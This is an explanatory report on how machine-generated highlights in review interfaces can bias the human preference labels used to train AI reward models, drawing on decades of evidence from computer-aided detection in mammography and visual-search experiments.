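# How machine-generated highlights in review interfaces steer human feedback

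## Machine highlights, preference labels and reward models

A machine-generated highlight is a visual cue, such as a coloured background or a box, that software places on part of a text or an image to draw attention to it. Some of the tools people use to judge AI systems' answers now include these highlights. Developers use those judgments to train new models through a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes RLHF and related methods as using "the judgments of human annotators to shape large language model behaviour". A highlight that changes what a person notices can therefore change how a model later behaves.

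Medicine has the longer experience with machine-generated highlights. In breast screening, specialists called readers examine mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) and decide which women to recall for further tests. Since 1998 they have had computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious areas on a medical image. Mammography papers call these marks prompts. In *Computer Aided Detection*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues say that CAD should raise readers' sensitivity, the share of real cancers they recall, without lowering their specificity, the share of normal cases they correctly pass. In experiments, the prompts helped readers with some cancers and hurt them with others, so screening is worth examining before chatbots.

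### From an answer to a preference label

Suppose somebody asks a chatbot how penicillin came about and what it achieved. The chatbot produces two answers. Answer A, invented for this purpose, reads:

> Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1938, when he noticed that a mould had killed bacteria in a dish at St Mary's Hospital in London. Deaths from pneumonia fell during the 1940s, as the drug came into wide use. Penicillin therefore accounts for all of that fall.

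Answer A has two flaws that a reviewer should notice. The date is wrong, which anyone can check in seconds, since Fleming made the discovery in 1928. The flaw in the last sentence is harder to catch. Deaths did fall as penicillin spread, but that doesn't show penicillin caused the whole decline, because doctors had begun to treat pneumonia with sulfa drugs in the late 1930s. Answer B has little detail but no errors. It gives the right date, mentions the dish and leaves out the deaths.

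A highlighter, meaning the software or model that decides where the marks go, now processes both answers. Suppose it puts a yellow background on "1938" and marks nothing else. In the labelling tool Label Studio, according to its maker HumanSignal, the software requests a prediction from a connected model when a user opens a task, and then shows it to the annotator. Teams can also import predictions prepared earlier. Either way, the highlight can be on the screen before the reviewer (the person who labels or rates the answers) has read a word. In the typical CAD procedure that Alberdi and colleagues describe, by contrast, the reader is supposed to interpret the mammogram before switching on the prompts.

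A preference label records which of two answers, A or B, a reviewer picked after reading both. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (2025) gives a common format, which consists of the prompt, the two answers, and a 0 or 1 marking which answer the reviewer preferred. According to *Llama 2* (2023), annotators for Meta's chat models wrote a prompt and then chose between two responses from different variants of the model.

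A binary preference label doesn't record why a reviewer rejected an answer. The label is the same whether the reviewer objected to the date, objected to the reasoning, or never read past the highlighted passage.

### From labels to a reward model

Developers cannot ask a person about every answer a model produces in training, so they train a stand-in. A reward model is a model trained on preference labels to score answers, and its scores then train another model. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every answer a score and assumes that the chance of a reviewer preferring one answer to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

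P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) is the score of answer A, and sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. If A's score is higher by 1, the probability that the reviewer prefers A is about 0.73, and if it is higher by 2, the probability is about 0.88. Adding the same amount to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between scores matter.

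Fitting the model means adjusting the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Training does this by minimising the sum, over all labels, of −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). Each label pushes the chosen answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down, and the size of the push equals the probability that the current scores gave to the opposite choice. If the current gap is 2, the push is 0.12 for a label that agrees with it and 0.88 for one that contradicts it. If ten reviewers compare A and B, seven pick B, and there are no other data, the best fit puts B ahead by ln(7/3), or about 0.85.

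A real reward model computes its scores from the text, so it can score answers that no person has compared. This makes it useful, but it also spreads reviewers' habits to those answers. If reviewers reliably mark down wrong dates but seldom mark down bad inferences, the fitted model will tend to do the same for answers about tax law or chemistry. The fitting process does not distinguish whether a pattern reflects what reviewers care about or where the highlights were.

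### The four situations a mark can create

A highlighter's accuracy can vary from one passage to the next. Alberdi and colleagues classify the output of computer-aided detection (CAD) by whether a prompt falls on the cancer, falls only elsewhere, or is absent, and the same categories work for text.

| Situation | In the penicillin answer | In a mammogram |
|---|---|---|
| A real flaw, marked | Yellow on "1938" | A prompt on the cancer |
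| A sound passage, marked | Yellow on "St Mary's Hospital" | A prompt on normal tissue |
| A real flaw missed while something else is marked | Yellow on "1938", none on the last sentence | Prompts on the image, but none on the cancer |
| A real flaw missed with no marks at all | No yellow anywhere | A cancer, and no prompts |

A false mark is a highlight on a passage that has no flaw, and an unmarked flaw is a flaw the software did not highlight, whether or not it highlighted anything else.

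The two kinds of miss look different to the reviewer. When the date is highlighted in yellow, the reviewer checks it, finds a real error, and may feel that the whole answer has been checked. When nothing is highlighted, the page looks the same as it would for a flawless answer, and the reviewer may assume there are no errors.

Hits and misses also have to be counted differently in text. Alberdi and colleagues count case by case. They treat CAD as correct on a cancer case if a prompt falls on the cancer, even with stray prompts elsewhere, and as correct on a normal case only if it places no prompts. An AI answer often has several flaws, so each flaw has to be counted separately. The single highlight on "1938" counts as a hit for the date and a miss for the reasoning. A highlighter that is good at easy flaws and poor at hard ones will often produce this combination.

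The terms for the resulting mistakes come from research on pilots, and Alberdi and colleagues apply them to screening. An error of commission is acting on a wrong cue, such as marking the answer down over St Mary's Hospital. An error of omission is failing to act because no cue appeared, such as letting the last sentence pass. Both stem from automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's cue, or the absence of one, instead of checking for oneself.

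Over-reliance is narrower and easier to measure. It means doing worse with an aid than without it on the cases where the aid is wrong. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) made this comparison at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity* by giving raters an AI fact-checking assistant. The comparison needs an unaided group because many reviewers would miss the bad inference about penicillin even without highlights, and only the extra misses can be attributed to the highlighter.

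### Marks and stronger aids

A bare highlight gives a location and nothing more. The reviewer still has to work out what might be wrong there, and whether anything is. Other aids supply part of that work:

- **Retrieved evidence** would put a quotation from a reference work, with the year 1928 in it, next to the answer. The reviewer makes the comparison.
- **A written critique** would state that the date is wrong and explain why. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) shows a highlighted line of code together with a paragraph on the security hole in it, written by a model called CriticGPT.
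- **A suggested label** would select answer B in advance and let the reviewer change it. Labelbox, a labelling company, lets customers import such model-made labels into its editor for comparing answers, as a "warm start". In Potato's *Option Highlighting*, a feature of an open-source labelling tool, a language model picks the likeliest options, and the tool stars them and dims the rest.
- **A verdict** would declare the answer inaccurate, perhaps with a confidence figure.

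Tools combine these in different ways. Jain and colleagues tried nine versions of their assistant, built from search results, quoted evidence, reasoning, judgements and confidence scores. One version set two opposed arguments side by side. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) gave raters either up to three candidate answers with short rationales or a task split into smaller questions, many with answers already filled in.

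Results from these stronger aids only partly apply to highlights alone. A critique both directs attention and makes an argument, so a reviewer who goes wrong after reading one may have looked in the wrong place or may have believed a bad argument. A highlight contains no argument for a reviewer to believe, or for a sceptical one to refute.

Some highlights in labelling tools record a judgement the annotator has already made, rather than cueing one. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators coloured the passages they liked green and those they disliked red, then chose between two responses.

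### Why tools add marks

Reviewers spend much of their time looking for errors that may not be there. Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, tried to reduce this searching for professional translators who mark errors in machine translations and then score them. A system built on GPT-4 marked suspected errors first. The researchers deliberately chose a system that marks too much, reasoning that a person can delete a false mark faster than find a missed error. It placed about 1.5 marks per segment (a segment averaged 18 words), while annotators working without it had marked fewer than 0.5. This reasoning holds as long as people keep reading the unmarked text, and the researchers tested for the risk that they would not.

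Developers use machine assistance to save reviewers time and to help them evaluate output that is hard to check. OpenAI argued in 2024 that as ChatGPT improved, its remaining mistakes became subtler and harder for its trainers to spot. Shi and colleagues add that each new generation of models gives people longer and more complex output to evaluate. In *Model-in-the-Loop (MILO)*, Wang, Stevens and colleagues at Meta (2024) recommended model-made suggestions to shorten handling time and reduce annotators' mental load, but warned that annotators might rely on them too heavily, which would deprive the next model of the human feedback that the labelling was meant to collect.

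### Where reviewers meet marks today

The clearest documented use of machine highlights is in translation. *Pearmut* (Zouhar and Kocmi, 2026) describes an open-source rating platform on which a project can have a model mark errors before the raters start. The raters correct the marks and then score the translation from 0 to 100. The platform can also show several translations side by side, which makes the task similar to choosing between answers A and B. The 2026 translation contest at WMT, the field's annual conference, runs its human evaluation on Pearmut, although a project can use the platform without the pre-filled marks. *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial at Google in which professional translators started from marks made by an automatic system or a person, without being told which. They could delete, change or add marks.

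Pre-filled error marks are also suggested labels, because any mark that nobody deletes stays in the data as an error. Google's scoring scheme adds up penalties for the marked errors, so a false mark lowers a translation's score unless the rater deletes it.

According to Potato's *Productivity features*, an administrator supplies a list of words, and the tool draws coloured boxes around them when a text loads. A separate assistant, described in Potato's *AI Integration Internals*, prompts a language model to extract the keywords instead. The boxes from the administrator's list are cues and do not count as labels, though their colours can hint at one, such as green for words that suggest a positive review. The administrator can also have the tool box random words as distractors, to stop people from relying on the boxes alone. Potato records which boxes each annotator saw. Any later check on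 the boxes' influence needs such a log, because a preference label does not show what was highlighted.

OpenAI wrote in June 2024 that it was beginning to build models like CriticGPT into its RLHF labelling pipeline, which collects preference labels. These models attach a critique to each passage they highlight.

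## What marks on mammograms did to readers in controlled experiments

Much of the evidence on how marks affect readers comes from a trial of a computer-aided detection (CAD) program called R2 ImageChecker. Paul Taylor and colleagues at University College London ran the trial for Britain's Health Technology Assessment programme to find out whether CAD could make less qualified staff good enough to replace a radiologist as the second reader of a mammogram.

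*Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) describes an experiment in which 50 readers (30 radiologists, 15 radiographers and 5 breast clinicians) each read 180 cases, 60 of which were cancers. Screening had found 40 of the cancers and missed the other 20, and a panel of radiologists later classed those misses as errors. Every reader read every case twice, once with marks and once without, at least a week apart and in random order. The marks were on a paper printout next to the films. The organisers had shown the readers examples of typical false marks and told them to look at the films in the normal way first.

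On average, the marks made no significant difference. Without them, readers missed 24.7% of the cancers and wrongly recalled 18.3% of the normal cases, compared with 24.2% and 18.2% with the marks.

### What the average concealed

A group at City University in London obtained the raw data and found that the readers had not ignored the marks (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2005, *The use of Computer Aided Detection tools in screening mammography*). Without marks, the readers made 741 misses in 2,994 decisions about cancers, and 314 of those misses were on cancers that CAD marked correctly. If readers had acted on every correct mark and kept all their unaided catches, sensitivity would have risen by 10.5 percentage points. With the marks, misses on the correctly marked cancers fell only from 314 to 279, while misses on the remaining cancers rose from 427 to 445.

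Readers often change their minds between two readings of the same film, so the direction of the changes is better evidence of the marks' effect than the fact that a decision changed. On cancers that CAD had marked correctly, the reading with marks was better than the reading without them 147 times and worse 113 times. On cancers that CAD had missed, it was better 73 times and worse 89 times. A difference this large between the two groups would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.027).

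The clearest effect was on normal mammograms with no marks. Readers wrongly recalled 15.5% of these when unaided and 9.7% when they could see that CAD had marked nothing. They seem to have taken the absence of marks as reassurance, which made them more accurate on normal cases. The trial had only about 16 cancers that CAD had missed, too few to show clearly how often the same reassurance leads readers to miss a cancer.

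CAD also tended to miss the same cancers as readers. Unaided readers missed 14% of the cancers that CAD marked correctly, but 57% of those it didn't. Many of its correct marks were therefore on cancers that most readers would have recalled anyway.

### A set of cases loaded with misses

To study the missed cancers properly, the City group assembled a new set of 60 cases. Thirty were cancers, and CAD had missed 20 of them, marking only the wrong places on 11 and nothing on 9. The group made the set resemble the earlier ones as closely as possible so that readers would not notice how much worse CAD performed on it.

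Twenty readers from the original trial read the new set with marks. They caught 52% of the cancers, compared with 76% for readers with marks in the trial. Alberdi and colleagues could not tell whether the marks or the difficulty of the cases had caused the drop, so they recruited 19 other readers to read the same films without CAD. Those readers caught 68%. The table gives the share of correct decisions in each group.

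| What CAD had done | Without CAD | With CAD | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 90% | 81% | −9 |
| Cancer, marks only elsewhere | 66% | 53% | −13 |
| Cancer, no marks at all | 46% | 21% | −25 |
| Normal, with false marks | 87% | 92% | +5 |
| Normal, no marks | 88% | 94% | +6 |

Compared with the other readers, those with CAD did worst on cancers that had no marks. The differences were statistically significant for both kinds of missed cancer and for normal cases without marks, where the readers with CAD did better. The other two differences were not significant.

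This comparison is weaker than the one in the trial. The two groups were different people and were not randomly assigned, because the idea for the second study came from the results of the first. Differences in qualification probably don't explain the gap, since 12 of the 20 readers with CAD were radiologists, compared with 6 of the 19 without it.

Readers with CAD did 9 points worse even in the top row of the table, which is more worrying because correct marks should have helped them. They were also better at passing normal cases. Both results could have arisen because this group was simply more reluctant to recall anyone. Subtracting the 9 points from the other losses gives a rough correction, leaving 16 points for cancers with no marks and 4 for cancers with marks only elsewhere. This may overcorrect, because working with CAD could itself have made the readers more reluctant.

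Some of the cancers may also have been impossible to see. Six senior readers from the unaided group re-examined the 30 cancers, this time knowing where each one was. Alberdi and colleagues used their judgements to reclassify six of the cancers as normal, then recalculated sensitivity. It was 73% without CAD and 61% with it. For cancers with no marks, it was 54% without CAD and 33% with it, and for those with marks only elsewhere, 67% and 55%. These differences remain significant, but four of the six reclassified cancers had no marks, so the largest effect in the experiment is based on five cancers.

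The case mix was also artificial, with cancers making up half the cases, far more than in ordinary screening. But both groups saw the same films, so prevalence alone can't account for the gap. The high rate of CAD misses matters more. The readers knew from the trial that CAD was sensitive, and nobody told them that it would do worse here. Ten of the 20 filled in a questionnaire afterwards. Four of them thought CAD had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful than in the trial because fewer seemed distracting. The experiment shows what can happen when people keep trusting a tool after it is moved to cases it handles badly, but it is a poor guide to the size of the effect in everyday use.

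### From whole cases to single features

A recall decision covers a whole case, so a reader can fail to pick out a cancer as suspicious and still recall the woman because of something else. *CAD in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2008) estimates that this happened in about 13.5% of recalls of women with cancer in the original trial. It happened 196 times with marks and 196 times without, though only 78 of these were the same reader making the same mistake on the same case both times.

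To get past this problem, the researchers went back to the trial's paper forms, on which readers had drawn the position of each feature that concerned them and rated their suspicion from 1 to 5. They left out 14 cancers that all 50 readers had recalled both times. On the other 45 mammograms, an expert radiologist had located 82 features of cancer. CAD had marked 48 of them correctly, put the wrong type of mark on one and left 33 unmarked. A rating of 3 or higher counted as identifying a feature as suspicious.

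With computer-aided detection (CAD), the probability that a reader identified a correctly marked feature rose by 0.0202, or about one more feature identified for every 50 with a correct mark. For the 34 features without a correct mark, it fell by 0.0372, or about one fewer identified for every 27. When CAD falsely marked harmless tissue, the probability that a reader would call that tissue suspicious rose by 0.049, or about one extra mistake for every 20 false marks. This last figure comes only from mammograms that also contained a cancer, because the team had not yet transcribed the forms for normal cases.

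These effects are far smaller than those in the loaded set, but they come from a much better comparison, because the same readers judged the same features under both conditions, in random order, and CAD performed roughly as the readers had reason to expect.

### When marks catch more than they lose

The feature-level results lead to a simple way of working out whether a set of marks helps people find more real features or fewer. Let R be the share of real features that the software marks correctly. Let the gain be the rise in the probability of identifying a marked feature, and the loss the fall in that probability for a feature without a correct mark. Then:

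net effect = R × gain − (1 − R) × loss

In the trial R was 48/82, or about 0.59, so the net effect was (48/82 × 0.0202) − (34/82 × 0.0372), or about −0.0036. This is the weighted average of the two parts, so it matches the average change that Alberdi and colleagues reported across all 82 features, which they could not distinguish from zero. A null average can therefore consist of a real benefit and a real harm of nearly equal size.

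Setting the net effect to zero gives the break-even point:

break-even R = loss / (gain + loss)

The break-even rate of correct marking here is 0.0372 / 0.0574, or about 0.65. CAD would have had to mark 54 of the 82 features correctly, instead of 48, before readers identified more features with it than without it. The rate is above one half because each missing mark reduced the number of features readers identified by nearly twice as much as each correct mark increased it.

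The figure of 0.65 is very uncertain. The paper gives a one-sided 95% bound for each effect, and the gain could be as small as 0.0001, in which case almost no highlighter would break even. If the loss were instead at its bound of 0.012, the break-even point would be about 0.37. Counting whole cases also changes the result. CAD correctly marked 45 of the trial's 60 cancers, so R was 0.75. The gain, from the miss rates in the 2005 analysis, was about 0.016 and the loss about 0.023, which gives a net effect of roughly +0.006 and a break-even point of 0.60. Neither the gain nor the loss is statistically significant when whole cases are counted.

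The formula also leaves out false marks, which have to be counted separately. A highlighter can usually raise R by marking more passages, but some of the extra marks will be false, and in this trial every 20 false marks produced about one wrong suspicion. Whether marking more is worthwhile depends on how much worse a missed cancer is than a false alarm.

### Stronger readers and harder cancers

In *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) searched the same trial data for differences between the 50 readers that an average can conceal. From the unaided readings, they measured a cancer's difficulty as the share of readers who missed it, and a reader's ability as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. A reader who recalls cancers and normal cases equally often scores 0 for ability, and a perfect reader scores 1. The 50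 readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76.

They then fitted two regression models for the probability that a given reader would recall a given cancer, one with marks and one without, and mapped the difference between the two. Based on this map, they divided the readers at an ability of 0.65 and the cancers at a difficulty of 0.5. For the 44 weaker readers on the 45 easier cancers, sensitivity rose by 0.016 with CAD (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.028). For the 6 strongest readers on the 15 harder cancers, it fell by 0.145 (0.034 to 0.257). CAD had correctly marked only 4 of those 15 cancers.

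If this is right, marks do the most harm to the readers best able to find cancers the software misses. But the evidence is limited. It covers 89 decisions by six readers on 15 cancers (one decision is missing), so a drop of 0.145 is a net loss of about 13 correct decisions. Povyakalo and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. They chose the cutoffs after seeing where the effects were largest, then measured the effects on the same data, which tends to exaggerate the effects and make the confidence intervals too narrow.

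The result may also partly reflect regression to the mean. The six readers qualified as the strongest on their unaided readings, and some were probably lucky, so they would be likely to do a little worse the next time, with or without marks. Povyakalo and colleagues think this had little influence, because a reader's ability score correlated only weakly with sensitivity. The 2008 analysis guards against the problem better, since it rated readers on both sets of readings together. It also found that the top 10–20% of readers did worse with marks when features were moderately difficult. CAD had marked those features correctly, so missing marks can't be the whole explanation. Taylor and colleagues, who ran the trial, had found no evidence that CAD affected able and less able readers differently.

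### Two more experiments with radiologists

Almost all of this evidence comes from one group of researchers, one CAD program and an overlapping pool of British readers. Stephen Taplin and colleagues ran an independent test in 2006. As Patient Care Online reported, 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms with and without CAD, in sessions six months apart. Two-thirds of the women had developed breast cancer within two years of the mammogram. Overall sensitivity hardly changed. The radiologists identified 63.2% of the cancers that appeared within a year without CAD, and 62% with it. According to a handbook chapter by Alberdi and colleagues, radiologists using CAD again caught more of the visible cancers that it had marked and fewer of the visible ones it hadn't.

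The same chapter describes work in which Bin Zheng and colleagues deliberately varied the quality of the marks. Seven radiologists read digitised mammograms under five conditions, one without marks and four with different rates of missed cancers and false marks. When the marks got worse, the radiologists missed more cancers in the areas without marks. This is the most direct evidence from mammography that the quality of the marks affects how well people read the rest of the image.

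### Laboratory search experiments

Testing why this happens is difficult with mammograms because nobody can control exactly how hard each cancer is to see, so psychologists have built simpler search tasks. In *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024) asked people to find a rotated T among rotated Ls. Each display had 12 letters behind visual noise that imitated breast tissue, and a third of the displays contained a T. The analysis covered 163 people, nearly all of whom took part online.

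The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. The first group saw no marks. When a display contained a T, the second group saw a red circle around it 75% of the time and around an L 25% of the time. For the third group, these percentages were reversed. Both groups with circles also saw a circle on half of the displays without a T. The researchers did not tell either group how reliable the circles were.

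Overall, people found 78% of the Ts with reliable circles, 67% with unreliable circles and 63% with none. But when a usually reliable circle marked the wrong letter, people found only 42%, 21 points less than the group without circles. When an unreliable circle did so, they found 62%, almost the same as that group.

Search times suggest a reason. People who had learned to trust the circles stopped looking sooner. When there was no T and the circle was on an L, the group with reliable circles gave up after 3.3 seconds on average, compared with 4.5 seconds for the group with unreliable circles and 4.4 for the group without circles. That group was quick even on displays without a circle (3.5 seconds), so trust in the circles had changed how they approached the whole task, and seeing one shortened the search a little further.

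The net-effect formula also fits these results. The table lists them alongside those of the British trial. All values are in percentage points except R and the break-even point.

| Experiment | R | Gain | Loss | Net effect | Break-even R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British trial, single features | 0.59 | 2.0 | 3.7 | −0.4 | 0.65 |
| British trial, whole cancers | 0.75 | 1.6 | 2.3 | +0.6 | 0.60 |
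| Letter search, reliable circles | 0.75 | 26 | 21 | +14 | 0.45 |
| Letter search, unreliable circles | 0.25 | 21 | 1 | +4.5 | 0.05 |

The break-even point varies from task to task, because the gain and the loss both depend on how much people trust the marks, and that trust depends on how good the marks have been so far. In the letter search, unreliable circles did no net harm because people kept searching.

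Marks start to do harm when their quality falls but readers trust them as much as before. If people who had learned to rely on the good circles suddenly got the bad ones and searched as before, the formula would give 0.25 × 26 − 0.75 × 21, a net loss of about 9 points. Something similar probably happened with the loaded set of mammograms. Its readers had come from a trial in which CAD marked three out of four cancers, but in this set it marked one out of three.

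Worse marks made the radiologists in Zheng's study miss more, so they did not protect themselves as the letter searchers did. The number of false marks may explain the difference. A letter display never had more than one circle, while an earlier evaluation of R2 ImageChecker counted about two marks per case. Checking many false marks takes effort, even for a reader who no longer trusts them.

Trafton Drew, Corbin Cunningham and Jeremy Wolfe ran an eye-tracking experiment in 2012, also with red circles as simulated CAD marks. As Moher and colleagues summarise it, people looked at less of the display when marks were present, and they missed more targets when a mark was on something other than a target. They did not finish any faster, so the evidence for a shortened search in this experiment comes from the smaller area they looked at.

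AuntMinnieEurope's *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* (2015) reports on a British eye-tracking study of radiologists searching real CT scans of the colon for polyps. Marks drew their eyes to the polyps sooner, but the radiologists spent longer on each scan. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a study of chest X-rays, notes that few researchers have measured how computer-aided detection (CAD) displays change the way people search.

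### Why readers miss more of what has no mark

The letter experiment supports the explanation that people stop searching too early, but the evidence for it in mammography is weaker. In the 2008 analysis, the probability that readers drew features that lacked a correct mark on their forms was 0.047 lower when they used CAD. They may have stopped searching before they reached those features, but they may also have noticed and dismissed them, since the forms asked only for features that seemed to need attention. Alberdi and colleagues wrote in 2005 that they had found no evidence of reduced attention in the trial or the follow-up studies.

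They thought it more likely that readers had seen the features and used the marks to decide what they meant. Their colleagues at the University of Edinburgh watched readers at work for about a month in total and asked them to think aloud. One reader, looking at a dense breast, said "without the prompt I'd probably let it go", then decided she would probably recall the woman. Others treated a missing mark as a reason not to recall. CAD's makers had intended the marks only to draw attention, and had warned users not to drop a finding because the device hadn't marked it. The false marks in the trial fit this account, since they made readers more suspicious of harmless tissue, which they could do only if readers took them as evidence.

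In the loaded set, the loss was about twice as large for cancers on mammograms with no marks as for cancers on mammograms marked only elsewhere. This makes more sense if readers took a printout without marks as a sign that the whole case was normal. If marks did harm mainly by drawing attention away from the cancer, the loss should have been larger when there were marks elsewhere. False recalls also fell on normal mammograms without marks, which fits the same explanation and comes from the original trial, which had a stronger design.

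Expecting marks might also change what readers do before they see them. A reader who knows that CAD will offer a second opinion may pass a borderline case at first, expecting a mark if it matters, and then leave it passed if no mark appears. Alberdi and colleagues point out that this reader would not have broken the rule against dropping a finding because CAD didn't mark it, since there was no finding to drop. *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?* (Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues, 2019) describes a related possibility, that readers search less thoroughly the first time because they know a second search will follow. Showing marks late could still help. In the experiments in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022), people missed fewer targets overall when they searched before seeing the marks.

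Finally, readers who have just dismissed several obviously false marks may be inclined to dismiss a true one too. This could help to explain why some of the strongest readers did worse even on features that CAD had marked correctly.

These explanations are compatible, and the mammography data can't show how much each contributes. They call for different remedies. Making readers look at the whole image would help if they stop searching too early, but it would do little for a reader who has already seen the cancer and dismissed it.

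### Whether it is a mistake to trust the absence of marks

Some of this behaviour may be reasonable. In each of the trial's three sets of 60 cases, CAD left one or two cancers and between 6 and 11 normal cases without any marks. An unmarked case therefore had between a 1 in 12 and a 1 in 4 chance of being a cancer, compared with 1 in 3 for the trial as a whole. Most cases had marks, many of them false, so an unmarked printout was often more informative than a marked one. Alberdi and colleagues argue that telling readers to ignore this information altogether could be "normatively incorrect", meaning that following the instruction would make their decisions worse. They also doubt that people could comply.

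The people in the letter experiment seem to have estimated the odds fairly well. When a circle was on an L, the chance that there was a T somewhere else was 20% if the circles were reliable and 43% if they were unreliable. Asked afterwards, the two groups guessed 23% and 37% on average. The first group had less reason to keep searching and searched less. But stopping early is rational only if the time saved is worth the targets missed, and Moher and colleagues note that a fuller search would have had little downside for these people except the extra time.

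That trade looks much worse when the target is a cancer. Relying on averages is also a problem. The absence of marks is good evidence about a typical case, but readers need help with the hard cases, which CAD handles badly. It failed to correctly mark 11 of the 15 hardest cancers in the trial. A missing mark on a puzzling feature is therefore weak evidence that the feature is harmless, unless CAD leaves harmless features of the same kind unmarked far more often than cancerous ones. To give a missing mark the right weight, a reader would need to know how often CAD misses that kind of feature, which an overall sensitivity figure doesn't show.

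## What happened in breast screening programmes

At least a third of the cases in the experiments were cancers, compared with about 5 in 1,000 in ordinary screening. A radiologist who reads 2,000 screening mammograms a year therefore sees about ten cancers. At the rates in the British trial, absent marks would cause this radiologist to overlook one extra cancer about every 17 years. Nobody could notice that in a single clinic, so the evidence from practice comes from pooled records and large trials.

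### CAD in American clinics

American clinics took up CAD quickly after regulators approved it in 1998. By 2008, radiologists used it for 74% of screening mammograms of patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. The statistician Donald Berry, quoted in *CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows* (Yee, 2011), said it was popular because manufacturers built it into digital equipment, Medicare paid for it, and readers found the marks comforting, "even though the comfort may be misplaced".

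In 2007, Joshua Fenton and colleagues published a study of the effects of computer-aided detection (CAD), using records of 222,135 women screened at 43 facilities in three states between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the facilities adopted CAD during that time, all using R2 ImageChecker, the program in the British trial. Afterwards their recall rate rose from 10.1% to 13.2%, their specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and they did about 20% more biopsies. Their recall rate ended above the 11.2% at the 36 facilities without CAD, so the rise was more than the return to average that may happen anyway at clinics that recall unusually few women.

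The evidence of a benefit was weaker. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but only 156 of the women screened with CAD had cancer, so the rise could easily be due to chance. The seven facilities found 4.15 cancers per 1,000 mammograms before CAD and 4.20 with it. Fenton and colleagues estimated that clinics using CAD would recall about 157 more women, and do biopsies on 15 of them, to find one more cancer.

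Ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), an early form of cancer that has not spread beyond the milk ducts, also rose from 28% to 37% of the cancers found. CAD tends to mark calcifications, specks of calcium that often reveal DCIS, which Fenton and colleagues thought might explain the rise. If so, the marks steered radiologists towards the type of cancer that the software was best at finding.

Fenton and colleagues repeated the analysis in 2011 in *Effectiveness of Computer-Aided Detection in Community Mammography Practice*. They used a larger dataset of more than 1.6 million mammograms from 90 facilities, 25 of which adopted CAD. Specificity fell much less this time, from 91.9% to 91.4% according to NEJM Clinician. With CAD, the odds of recalling a woman who had cancer were 1.06 times as high (95% confidence interval 0.84 to 1.33). Any gain again came from DCIS, and for invasive cancer the odds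 were 0.96 times as high.

Both studies covered the years when many radiologists were still getting used to CAD. Constance Lehman and colleagues (2015) dealt with this by using digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009. They compared readings by 271 radiologists, 495,818 with CAD and 129,807 without it. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without, specificity was 91.6% and 91.4%, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD did not change the results.

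That study included 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and some without. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without it. After adjustment, their odds of catching a given cancer were about half as high with CAD (odds ratio 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97). Comparing radiologists with themselves removes differences in skill, so this is the closest match in routine practice to the laboratory result. It also fits Taplin's experiment, in which detection of unmarked cancers fell from 37.4% to 30.1% with CAD, as Patient Care Online reported.

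But this result comes from one subgroup analysis, and its confidence interval nearly reaches 1. Lehman and colleagues advise caution. These radiologists typically used CAD for 93% of their readings, so the few they did without it may have been unusual, and clinics may have used CAD more often on difficult mammograms. The study also did not record which cancers CAD had marked, so we cannot tell whether the additional missed cancers were ones CAD had not marked.

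### One reader with CAD against two readers

In Britain two people normally read each mammogram, so the practical question there was whether CAD could replace one of them. Gilbert and colleagues tested this in the CADET II trial, reported in *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008). They randomly assigned 31,057 women at three English centres to double reading, a single reader with CAD, or both, in the ratio 1:1:28, so nearly every woman had her mammogram read both ways.

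Two readers found 199 of 227 cancers, and one reader with CAD found 198. The recall rate was 3.4% for two readers and 3.9% for one with CAD, so the single reader with CAD recalled about five more women per 1,000. *Is computer aided detection (CAD) cost effective in screening mammography?*, which used the trial's data, reports detection rates of 7.06 per 1,000 for two readers and 7.02 for one with CAD.

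The 227 cancers seem to be those that at least one of the two methods found. If so, both methods found 170 of them and each found nearly 30 that the other missed, so they detected about the same number of cancers, but in partly different women.

The result was good for CAD, but it does not show that the marks helped. The trial had no group in which a single reader worked without CAD, and such a reader might have done almost as well. The readers may also have searched more carefully than they would in daily work. According to the medical physicist Robert Nishikawa, they knew that in a small fraction of cases CAD would give no output and they would have to rely on themselves.

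### Why the studies disagree

The table shows each result without CAD first and with CAD second. For CADET II, "without CAD" means two readers.

| Study | Comparison | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cancers found per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fenton, 2007 | 7 facilities before and after CAD | 80.4%, 84.0% | 90.2%, 87.2% | 4.15, 4.20 |
| Fenton, 2011 | 25 facilities before and after CAD | No significant change | 91.9%, 91.4% | 3.6, 3.2 |
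| Lehman, 2015 | Readings without and with CAD | 87.3%, 85.3% | 91.4%, 91.6% | 4.1, 4.1 |
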